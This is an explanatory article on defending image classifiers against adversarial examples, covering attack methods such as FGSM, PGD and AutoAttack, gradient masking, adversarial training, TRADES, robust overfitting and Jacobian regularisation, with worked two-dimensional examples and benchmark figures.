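# Adversarial training and Jacobian regularisation as defences for classifiers

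## Classifiers, small perturbations and the input Jacobian

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, chains of simple numerical layers whose weights are adjusted during training until the network labels a large set of examples correctly. They are often very accurate on new pictures of the same kind, but someone who knows the network can change the label by altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) gives a typical case. An ordinary Swin Transformer, a common recent architecture, labelled 84.19% of test photographs correctly, but 0% when a standard set of attacks could shift each colour value by up to 4/255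 of its range.

Two families of defence change how the network learns. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and trains it on the altered pictures. In Jacobian regularisation, the developer trains the model on unaltered pictures and adds a penalty on how fast its outputs vary with its input.

### Scores, probabilities and loss

Write x for the picture, a list of d numbers between 0 and 1. For K classes the network computes K raw scores z₁, …, z_K, the logits, which together form the output f(x). The predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that sum to one:

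pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Training requires a single number that measures how wrong the model is, usually the cross-entropy loss L = −log p_c, where p_c is the probability the model gives the correct class c. The loss is close to zero when p_c is near one, and it grows without limit as p_c falls towards zero.

The hidden layers lie between the pixels and the logits. A hidden layer's activations, the numbers it passes on, are a representation of the picture. Unless a source specifies otherwise, "representation" refers to the activations of the penultimate layer, which is the last hidden layer before the logits.

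### What the attacker may do

An attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so every claim of robustness needs a stated limit. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual definition. If the model classifies an input x correctly, then x + δ is an adversarial example if it is a valid image, lies within distance ε of x, and gets a different top-scoring class. The perturbation budget ε means little without the norm used to measure distance. An L-infinity budget lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to ε. An L2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, which can be concentrated in a few pixels or spread over all of them.

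Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that these norms are a crude stand-in for what real attackers do. They still use the norms because the limits are precise enough to test, and because a model that fails under small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defence. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the model and works from its outputs on chosen inputs, or from a substitute model. Carlini and colleagues treat the white-box case as the proper test, since robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box attackers, but not the reverse.

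Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly without an attack. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) defines robust accuracy, for its public leaderboard, as the share on which the model stays correct for every change within the budget. Computing that share exactly is intractable in general and NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Researchers instead run an attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly, which gives an upper bound because a stronger attack might cause more errors. This bound can be far too high. When Croce and Hein re-tested 49 published models with one fixed set of attacks, they found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, and by more than ten percentage points in 13.

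Four image collections recur in this literature:

- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes; the usual budgets are 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2.
- CIFAR-100 has as many images of the same size in 100 classes, and researchers use the same budgets.
- Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes at 64 by 64 pixels; RobustBench has no leaderboard for it, and many papers simply carry over 8/255.
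- ImageNet, in its standard version, has 1.2 million training and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 classes, and the usual L-infinity budget is 4/255.

### From a change in pixels to a change in scores

How far do the logits move when an attacker adds δ to the input? For small δ the answer comes from the input Jacobian J(x), a matrix with one row per class and one column per input value. The entry in row i and column k is the rate at which logit i changes as input value k changes. For CIFAR-10 the matrix has 10 rows and 3,072 columns. The first-order Taylor expansion is

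f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x)δ

Le, Tariq and Woo (2024), in *Bridging Optimal Transport and Jacobian Regularization by Optimal Trajectory*, use this line to set the two defences side by side. Subtract f(x) from both sides, and the left becomes the change in output, f(x + δ) − f(x), while the right becomes J(x)δ. Adversarial training acts on the left. The developer finds a harmful δ, runs the network on x + δ, and adjusts the weights so that the output there is close to the output at x or, in other versions, so that it gives the correct label. Jacobian regularisation acts on the right. It needs no δ at all, because a small J makes the product small in every direction:

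‖J(x)δ‖₂ ≤ ‖J(x)‖₂ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖J(x)‖_F ‖δ‖₂

Here ‖J‖₂ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which J can stretch a vector, and ‖J‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of J's squared entries.

Evaluating the network at x + δ gives its true output, including the effects of curvature, but the developer learns about only those changes that the attack found. The Jacobian at x covers all directions at once, but how well it describes the network elsewhere in the allowed region depends on second-order effects.

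The attacks below use a different derivative, the loss-input gradient ∇ₓL, which is a single vector with one entry per input value. It follows from J in two steps. Write the cross-entropy loss in terms of the logits:

L = −z_c + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Differentiating with respect to logit i gives pᵢ for a wrong class and p_c − 1 for the correct one. If y is the one-hot label, a vector with 1 in the position of the correct class and 0 elsewhere, both cases are pᵢ − yᵢ. The chain rule then gives

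∇ₓL = J(x)ᵀ(p − y)

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a weighted sum of the rows of J, where the weights are the model's errors in probability, p − y. This gradient can be small because the Jacobian is small, or because the model is so confident of the correct class that p − y is almost zero. In the second case, the logits may still change steeply with the input.

### A worked example in two dimensions

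In an example with two classes and an input x of two numbers, the correct class's score exceeds the other's by m(x) = w·x, where w = (3, −4). At x = (1, 0.5), m = 3 − 2 = 1, so the model is right. It is wrong when m is below zero, and the decision boundary is the line m = 0.

In L2, the most damaging direction is opposite to w. Each unit of distance in that direction lowers m by the Euclidean length of w, which is 5, so the boundary is 1/5 away, at (0.88, 0.66). Under an L-infinity limit, the attacker moves both coordinates by the full amount, each in its harmful direction. Each unit then lowers m by |3| + |−4| = 7, so the boundary is 1/7 away, or about 0.143. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 is therefore too small to change the classification, because the worst input is (0.9, 0.6), where m = 2.7 − 2.4 = 0.3. A budget of 0.2 would be enough, since m could fall to −0.4.

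With a lead of 1, softmax gives the correct class a probability of 0.731. For two classes, the gradient J(x)ᵀ(p − y) reduces to −(1 − 0.731)w, or about (−0.81, 1.08). The signs of its entries match the directions in which the attacker moved.

Halving w makes the scores half as sensitive, but it also halves the lead, so the boundary stays where it was. Shrinking the Jacobian therefore improves robustness only if the lead shrinks proportionally less. This is why developers add the penalty to the ordinary loss, which favours large leads.

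Real images differ from this example mainly in their number of dimensions. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that if the n weights of a linear score have average size a, an L-infinity change of ε can shift the score by εan. The shift grows with n although no pixel value changes by more than ε. A 224 by 224 ImageNet picture in three colours has 150,528 values, so an ε of 4/255 can shift such a score by about 2,360 times a. Random noise of the same size per value would typically shift it by about six times a, if the weights were all of equal size, because most of the effects cancel.

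Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from this that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Later evidence suggests that this is not the full explanation. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the input space into regions and are exactly linear within each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an ordinary input and its adversarial counterpart lie in different regions, and that the network is significantly less linear along the path between them than along a path in a random direction. The first-order expansion can still be useful, because a network's output can be close to linear along a path that crosses many regions, but it is less reliable in the direction an attacker chooses than in a random one.

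### FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, applies the linear calculation to any network. The attacker runs the picture through the model, computes ∇ₓL by backpropagation, keeps only the sign of each entry, and adds ε times those signs to the picture:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

For a linear two-class model, FGSM gives the worst possible L-infinity change of size ε. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s in the MNIST dataset. The model erred on 1.6% of the clean digits and on 99% of the attacked ones at ε = 0.25. For a deep network, how well FGSM works depends on how accurate the linear approximation is over the full length of the step, and Carlini and colleagues warn against using FGSM as the only test.

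Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the one long step with several short ones. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the standard attack. The attacker starts at x or at a random point within the budget, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and takes a step of size α in the direction of the gradient's signs. If the result lies outside the allowed region, the attacker projects it back. In L-infinity, this only means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid range. The attacker then repeats the process from the new point; PGD-20 denotes twenty such steps. Because PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, it can follow a curved loss surface.

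Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Croce and Hein later identified two weaknesses in standard PGD, its fixed step size and its reliance on the cross-entropy loss. They developed Auto-PGD to address the fixed step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at preset iterations. If fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best point found.

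AutoAttack combines two forms of Auto-PGD with two older attacks, all with fixed settings, so that nobody has to tune them for each defence:

1. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD on a loss that divides the correct class's lead by a gap between other logits, so that multiplying all the logits by a constant changes nothing. It runs once towards each of nine wrong classes.
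3. FAB, which also aims at nine wrong classes but looks for the smallest change that alters the label, whatever the budget.
4. Square Attack, a black-box attack that makes random changes, keeps those that help, and uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. RobustBench runs each attack only on the inputs that all the earlier attacks failed on.

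### Gradient masking

FGSM and PGD find adversarial examples by following gradients, so a model with misleading gradients can defeat them and remain just as vulnerable. This is called gradient masking. Multiplying the two-dimensional model's logits by 1,000 is enough to cause it. Every decision stays the same and the boundary is still 1/7 away, but the lead at x is now 1,000 and the probability of the wrong class is exp(−1000), which a computer rounds to zero. Then p − y is zero and so is the loss-input gradient. FGSM with a budget of 0.2, which would have changed the original model's decision, now returns the input unchanged.

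Croce and Hein found much the same thing in a published CIFAR-10 defence with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Auto-PGD reduced its accuracy only to 79.67% with the cross-entropy loss, but to 41.16% with the scale-free loss. Dividing the logits by a large constant alone made ordinary PGD far more effective.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference that claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning gradients that were missing, random or numerically unusable. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients.

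Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues recommend overlapping checks:

- More steps. An attack with many steps should beat FGSM. If doubling the number of steps still raises the success rate, the attack had not finished, and the reported accuracy is too high.
- Larger budgets. Success should rise with ε until the model is no better than guessing. A curve that levels off early points to a failing attack, since with no limit on the change every classifier can be fooled.
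- Gradient-free attacks. These have less information, so they should do worse than white-box attacks. If random search or Square Attack finds adversarial examples where PGD finds none, the gradients are probably at fault.

A CIFAR-10 model in the AutoAttack study failed the third check. Its accuracy was 32.34% under the best gradient-based attack, 20.44% under Square Attack alone, and 18.50% under all four attacks together. When Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack 30 times for RobustBench, the model's accuracy fell to 7.40%.

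Passing the checks for gradient obfuscation is weaker evidence than failing them. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied a defence that adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the five warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues. On 100 ImageNet classes at a budget of 2/255, the noise appeared to raise accuracy under ten-step PGD from 65.44% to 70.26%. When the attack averaged each gradient over 25 noise samples, accuracy was 62.70%, lower than without the defence.

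Penalties on the Jacobian or the loss-input gradient need particular care here, because they deliberately shrink the gradient that PGD follows. If an attack is then weak, the decision boundary may have moved further from the input, or the gradient may only have stopped guiding the attack well. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues therefore tested their gradient-penalised model with AutoAttack and also ran the checks of Carlini and colleagues. Under 100-step PGD, the model's accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as they raised the perturbation budget to 32/255, without the early levelling-off that gradient masking tends to produce.

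## How adversarial training works

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training pictures as they are. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst loss an attacker could cause on each picture within the perturbation budget. With θ for the network's weights and S for the set of allowed changes, Mądry and colleagues wrote this aim as

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over pictures x and their labels y. The inner maximisation is the attack: for fixed weights, find the change δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training: find weights for which even that loss is low.

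If a developer could solve the inner problem exactly, finding a worst loss in S below log 2, about 0.69, would guarantee that no allowed change can alter the decision. This is because a cross-entropy loss below log 2 means that the correct class has a probability above one half. As in measuring robust accuracy, developers cannot compute the exact worst case in practice, so they use an actual attack instead.

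Early work on adversarial training mostly changed the attack used to generate training examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on FGSM examples in 2014. As Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) recount in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, other researchers later split FGSM's step into several smaller ones, and Mądry and colleagues added random starting points in 2017. When Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples at 8/255, it scored 95.1% under FGSM but 0.0% under the stronger PGD attack.

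### One training step

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 8/255 and seven attack steps of 2/255 each.

1. Attack. The developer takes a small batch of training pictures and runs PGD on each with the weights held fixed: a random start within the budget, then seven gradient steps with a projection after each.
2. Weight update. The developer feeds the final perturbed pictures to the network with their correct labels, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and takes one ordinary descent step.

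The attack on the next batch targets the updated network. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting the attack several times per batch, because the attack starts from a new random point each time a picture reappears in training.

In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, w = (3, −4), x = (1, 0.5), and the boundary is 0.143 from x in L-infinity distance. The worst input within a budget of 0.1 is (0.9, 0.6), where the correct class leads by 0.3 and has a probability of 0.574. The gradient of the loss with respect to w at that point is −(1 − 0.574) × (0.9, 0.6), or about (−0.383, −0.255). A descent step with a learning rate of 1 changes w to (3.383, −3.745), which increases the distance from x to the boundary to 0.212. A step with the same learning rate at the clean input would have increased it only to 0.187.

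On real pictures, adversarial training greatly improves accuracy under attack but substantially lowers clean accuracy. With ordinary training, the wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy but 3.5% under 20-step PGD. With PGD training, it reached 87.3% and 45.8%. Network size also matters more than in ordinary training. A narrower version of the network lost 13 points of clean accuracy instead of eight. Some very small networks could learn to classify handwritten digits with ordinary training, but gave every picture the same label when trained against PGD.

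### Why the gradient at the perturbed picture is the right one

The weight update treats the perturbed picture as a fixed training example. That looks wrong at first, because the worst perturbation depends on the weights: change θ, and δ should change too. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from 1967, says when the dependence can be ignored. Write φ(θ) for the worst loss on one picture. If the loss is continuously differentiable in the weights, and a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

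∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

For a very small change in the weights, the worst loss and the loss at δ* change by the same amount, so the developer can hold δ* constant while differentiating.

Real training breaks these conditions in two ways. Common network layers are not differentiable everywhere, though Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never reach a point where the derivative doesn't exist. The more serious problem is that PGD finds local maxima, which may not be global. Mądry and colleagues respond by applying the theorem to a smaller region in which the local maximum is the global one. The update then lowers the worst loss within that region, but it may not lower the loss from a worse perturbation elsewhere. A poor attack can even stop training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a case in which the weight gradient at a wrongly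 chosen point is zero, although changing the weights could still lower the worst loss.

Even with a perfect attack, a training step can increase the worst-case loss when two perturbations tie for the maximum. Suppose that, near θ = 0, their losses are 1 + θ and 1 − 2θ, where θ is a single weight. If the attack returns the first perturbation, the gradient is +1, so descent lowers θ by η. The first loss falls to 1 − η, but the second, now the worst, rises to 1 + 2η, however small the step. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample of this kind to the corollary that Mądry and colleagues had drawn from Danskin's theorem. Exact ties may be rare, but near-ties probably are not, since Mądry and colleagues found that PGD restarts reached widely separated maxima with similar losses.

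Latorre and colleagues proposed an alternative that, according to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), looks for the best weighted combination of the weight gradients at several adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 it raised robustness faster early in training. But ordinary PGD training did better on networks with the usual ReLU activations and batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain why. The case for taking the gradient at the PGD point therefore rests largely on the observation that the loss on perturbed training images falls steadily when developers do so.

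### TRADES

PGD training in this form never shows the network an unaltered picture, except by chance, and it has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, designed TRADES to provide one. They began by splitting the robust error, the share of inputs on which some allowed change produces a wrong label, into two parts. The natural error is the share that the model gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. TRADES has one loss term for each:

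L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max_{x′} L(f(x), f(x′))

Here f is the output after softmax, and x′ ranges over the pictures within the budget. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean picture. The second measures how far the prediction at x′ can differ from the prediction at x. Many implementations use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and multiply it by a weight β instead of 1/λ, as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) does. The notation often causes confusion because a large λ favours clean accuracy, while a large β favours robustness.

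Zhang and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness with an artificial example. Inputs lie on a line, and the correct label alternates between two classes in stretches of width ε. A classifier that labels every stretch correctly makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker can change its decision on every input. A classifier that always gives the same label is wrong half the time, but no attacker can make it worse. TRADES tends towards the first classifier as λ grows and towards the second as λ shrinks to zero. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, raising the weight 1/λ from 0.1 to 1 and then to 5 increased accuracy under 20-step PGD from 26.53% to 44.68% and 50.64%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 87.01% and 81.72%. On handwritten digits, the same range of weights reduced clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, so the size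 of the trade-off depends on the task.

PGD training compares the network's output at the perturbed picture with the correct label, whereas the second term of TRADES compares it with the output at the clean picture, x. If the network is wrong about x, this term keeps outputs near x close to the wrong answer, and only the first term corrects it. Because the second term needs no label, developers can also apply it to unlabelled pictures. Unlike the attack in PGD training, the one in TRADES increases the difference between the two outputs. That difference and its gradient are both zero at x, so Zhang and colleagues start the attack from x plus a little random noise.

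TRADES, with 1/λ = 6 and a larger network, reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% accuracy under 20-step PGD, while the model of Mądry and colleagues reached 87.30% and 47.04%. The TRADES model scores 53.08% under AutoAttack on RobustBench. Much of TRADES's lead over PGD training depended on when training stopped.

### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues found that adversarial training can make a network worse at classifying perturbed test pictures if it continues for too long, which they called robust overfitting. They repeated PGD training on CIFAR-10 and measured the error under a 10-step PGD attack throughout. The error on perturbed test pictures dropped to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, then climbed to 51.4% by the end, while the loss on perturbed training pictures kept falling. In ordinary deep learning, developers can usually train for as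 long as they like, because accuracy on new pictures keeps improving or levels off even after the network fits its training set perfectly.

Error was higher at the end of training than at the best checkpoint across several datasets and under both the L-infinity and L2 norms. Under L-infinity, the gap was 6.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 22.8 on ImageNet, although the final ImageNet error varied considerably. Under L2, it was 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 31.8 on ImageNet. The same happened with TRADES. When Rice and colleagues repeated it, error rose from 44.1% at the best checkpoint to 50.6% at the end.

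The simplest remedy is to keep the earlier checkpoint. Plain PGD training with early stopping had an error of 43.2%, practically the same as the 43.4% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match nearly all the gains claimed for newer algorithms up to 2020. Their main comparison uses the checkpoint with the best test-set score, which slightly understates the error, but the published TRADES figure was selected the same way, so the comparison is fair.

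More gradual learning-rate schedules smoothed the curve of robust test error, but the error showed the same rise at the end of training, and its lowest value was higher. When Rice and colleagues trained to convergence, weight penalties and augmentation methods that mask or blend training images did no better than early stopping. Only extra unlabelled data improved on early stopping, and only at selected epochs.

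A defence can therefore appear to beat adversarial training only because the baseline was trained for too long. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) question the objective itself, in which attacker and defender compete over the same loss. This min–max objective is still standard in recent work.

### Other norms and larger budgets

The objective covers only the changes in S, so it does not reward the network for classifying correctly just outside S. The sets that different norms allow overlap less than their usual budgets might suggest. On a CIFAR-10 picture, an L2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change a single value by 0.5, about 16 times what an L-infinity budget of 8/255 permits. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255, which the L-infinity budget permits, gives an L2 norm of 1.74, about three and a half times the L2 budget. *Adversarial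 Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) therefore claims good empirical robustness for adversarial training only against the norm used in training.

Mądry and colleagues tested both kinds of transfer. Their networks did at least as well at smaller budgets as at the training budget. The network for handwritten digits, trained at a budget of 0.3, failed abruptly soon above that limit. This may be because its first layer had become a few filters that ignore every pixel value below a threshold. These filters remove small changes completely but give no protection against changes that cross the threshold.

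The same network kept quite good accuracy under L2 PGD attacks of length 4.5, so its robustness may transfer between norms. However, this accuracy may be overestimated, because such filters can cause gradient masking, which weakens PGD.

Changes that no attacker designed can also be harmful. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model labelled 74.4% correctly, compared with 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% for the three models with L-infinity adversarial training. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which helps on average across all the corruptions in the same collection.

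### The best results so far

In RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table for L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255, the top model has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, so an attacker can still change the label on about a fifth of the images it classifies correctly. The model, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), is a WideResNet-94-16, a convolutional network 94 layers deep and 16 times the standard width. The table's newest entries date from 2024, so later work may have surpassed it. For L2 perturbations of up to 0.5, the top model has 95.54% clean accuracy and 84.97% robust accuracy.

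Larger networks and more training pictures account for a good part of the rise since TRADES, as these L-infinity entries from the same table suggest:

| Year | Network | Added training pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (TRADES) | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | extra data | 91.10% | 65.87% |
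| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The two 2020 entries come from one paper and use the same architecture. The extra data raised robust accuracy by almost nine points and clean accuracy by almost six. The 2023 entry does better than the 2021 one with half as many generated pictures, which its paper attributes to better diffusion models, the programs that generate the pictures. Larger networks also do better. With the same 100 million generated pictures, a ResNet-18 reached 58.50%, a WideResNet-28-10 63.38% and the WideResNet-70-16 66.10%.

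Small networks without such help perform much worse. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 with plain PGD training and measured 85.04% clean accuracy and 44.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding their own small module, which rescales the network's activations, raised accuracy by 9.5 points under 20-step PGD but by only three points under AutoAttack, to 47.28%.

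### Sparing the important parts of a picture

More data has reduced the loss of clean accuracy but has not removed it. Another proposal is to weaken the attack used in training. One explanation for the loss is that adversarial training destroys fragile but useful detail. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) tried to protect that detail in the salient pixels, those most important to the classification. They identified these pixels in each picture from either human annotations or the gradients of an already robust network. During training, the attack could change only the remaining pixels, but in the test afterwards, AutoAttack could change every pixel.

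Clean accuracy was higher than with plain PGD training in every comparison. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 74.39% to 82.34% for a ResNet-18 and from 83.85% to 86.07% for a WideResNet. On a collection of bird photographs, using gradient-based maps raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 34.63% to 57.21%.

At the full budget of 8/255, the CIFAR-10 WideResNet's robustness fell from 45.52% to 36.50%. Both CIFAR-100 networks also became less robust, as did both bird networks with gradient-based maps. With human-drawn maps, the bird networks gained about half a point to one point. At 1/255, the method did better than plain PGD training in every case. Redgrave and Czajka argue that small budgets deserve more weight, because the 330 people in their survey could usually spot a change of 8/255 but mostly missed the smallest ones.

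The CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 is the main exception, with robust accuracy rising from 28.40% to 35.10% at 8/255, but its baseline was weak. Gonçalves and colleagues got better clean and robust accuracy from the same architecture with plain PGD training than the new method did, although the training recipes differed. Redgrave and Czajka also tested a rival method that does roughly the reverse, shrinking the budget for the unimportant pixels. It reached 79.99% clean and 34.89% robust accuracy on the same ResNet-18, so it is doubtful that the new method's gain came from sparing the salient pixels in particular. Weakening the training attack in either way may have been enough to produce it.

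## How Jacobian and input-gradient penalties work

A developer who uses a derivative penalty instead of adversarial training minimises the average, over the unaltered training pictures, of

L(x, y) + λ · R(x)

Here R(x) is the penalty at x, and λ sets its weight relative to the ordinary loss. The main choice is which penalty to use as R.

### Three measures of sensitivity

In *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019) penalise ‖J‖_F², the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian J of the logits with respect to the input. Every logit contributes, including those of classes the model would never confuse with the correct one. The penalty equals the sum of the squares of J's singular values, which are the factors by which J stretches its input along its main directions.

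The spectral norm, ‖J‖₂, is the largest of those factors. It is an example of an operator norm, which is the maximum of ‖Jδ‖_q / ‖δ‖_p over all changes δ. Here p determines how the attacker's change is measured, and q how the resulting change in the logits is measured. The spectral norm uses Euclidean length for both. Under certain conditions, adversarial training amounts to penalising an operator norm, as the next section explains.

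The norm of the loss-input gradient, ‖∇ₓL‖₂ = ‖Jᵀ(p − y)‖₂, measures the size of only one weighted combination of the rows of the Jacobian J. Computing it also requires the correct label y, whereas J depends only on the network and the input.

To show why a small Jacobian should protect a classifier, Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, start from the distance to the decision boundary. To first order, the L2 distance from x to the nearest boundary is

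d ≈ min_{k ≠ c} (z_c − z_k) / ‖∇z_c − ∇z_k‖₂

where ∇z_k is row k of J. The numerator is the correct class's lead over class k, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which that lead can shrink as the input moves. Because ‖a − b‖² is never more than 2(‖a‖² + ‖b‖²), the denominator is at most √2 ‖J‖_F. The first-order distance is therefore at least the smallest lead divided by √2 ‖J‖_F.

In 2017, Hein and Andriushchenko had already proposed a penalty closer to this formula. Their cross-Lipschitz penalty sums the squared row differences ‖∇z_k − ∇z_j‖² over all pairs of classes. The number of pairs grows from 45 for ten classes to 4,950 for a hundred.

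### The penalties on two small matrices

A model with two classes and two input values might have the Jacobian diag(3, 1) at some input, meaning the matrix with 3 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its squared Frobenius norm is 9 + 1 = 10 and its spectral norm is 3. The matrix diag(√5, √5) has the same squared Frobenius norm, 5 + 5 = 10, but a spectral norm of only about 2.24.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input also depends on the model's confidence. Suppose class 1 is correct and J = diag(3, 1). At p = (0.6, 0.4), the error p − y is (−0.4, 0.4), so the gradient is (−1.2, 0.4), which has length 1.26. At p = (0.99, 0.01), the gradient is (−0.03, 0.01), which has length 0.03.

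| Jacobian | ‖J‖_F² | ‖J‖₂ | ‖∇ₓL‖₂ at p = (0.6, 0.4) | ‖∇ₓL‖₂ at p = (0.99, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(3, 1) | 10 | 3 | 1.26 | 0.03 |
| diag(√5, √5) | 10 | 2.24 | 1.26 | 0.03 |

Between the last two columns, the gradient becomes 40 times shorter, although the logits are exactly as sensitive to the input as before. Part of this drop reflects a real gain in robustness. With J unchanged, higher confidence means a larger lead (4.60 instead of 0.41), which increases the first-order distance to the boundary from 0.13 to 1.45.

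But scaling up the logits, as in the earlier example of gradient masking, raises confidence without moving the boundary. Multiplying the less confident model's logits by 11.3 also produces p = (0.99, 0.01). The gradient's length falls from 1.26 to 0.36, while ‖J‖_F² rises from 10 to about 1,284. A gradient penalty therefore encourages this useless rescaling during training, while a Jacobian penalty discourages it.

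The two matrices also show that a smaller spectral norm does not necessarily make a decision more robust. The difference between the rows has length √10 in both, so for the same gap between the logits, the decision boundary is equally far away. The spectral norm limits how far the logit vector can move, but the decision depends only on the difference between the two logits. The penalties also have different effects during training. On diag(3, 1), a spectral penalty reduces only the 3, until it equals the other singular value, while the squared Frobenius penalty reduces both values, each in proportion to its size.

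### Double backpropagation

Penalties on input derivatives are older than the study of adversarial examples. Hoffman and colleagues trace the idea to Drucker and LeCun, who introduced double backpropagation in 1991 and 1992. To improve accuracy on new data, they penalised the squared length of the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.

Ordinary backpropagation runs backwards through the network once, to find how the loss changes with each weight. Double backpropagation needs a second run:

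1. Run the picture through the network and compute the loss L.
2. Backpropagate to the input to obtain ∇ₓL, and keep a record of every operation in this calculation.
3. Add λ‖∇ₓL‖² to the loss.
4. Backpropagate through both the original calculation and the recorded one, to find how the total changes with each weight.

The last step uses mixed second derivatives, taken first with respect to the input and then the weights. Automatic-differentiation software computes them without new formulas, and developers use the same procedure for Jacobian penalties.

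In the two-dimensional example from the first section, with w = (3, −4), x = (1, 0.5) and p_c = 0.731, the gradient's squared length is (1 − p_c)²‖w‖². Its derivative with respect to w is

2(1 − p_c)² (w − p_c‖w‖² x)

A descent step on the first term shortens w, while one on the second adds a multiple of x to w, as ordinary training does to raise the lead. The second term has the larger effect here. A step with a learning rate of 0.01 changes w to about (3.022, −3.981), which shortens the gradient from 1.34 to 1.31. Almost all of this reduction comes from the lead rising from 1 to 1.03, since the length of w barely changes, from 5 to 4.998. The L2 distance to the boundary increases slightly, from 0.200 to 0.206.

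If the whole score is in one logit, the squared Frobenius norm is ‖w‖². The same step on this penalty only multiplies w by 0.98, so the boundary stays where it was.

### Estimating the Frobenius norm from one random direction

Backpropagation computes the gradient of one number at a time, so computing J exactly takes one backward pass per class, which means 10 passes for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. Hoffman and colleagues instead project the outputs onto a random direction and use a single backward pass.

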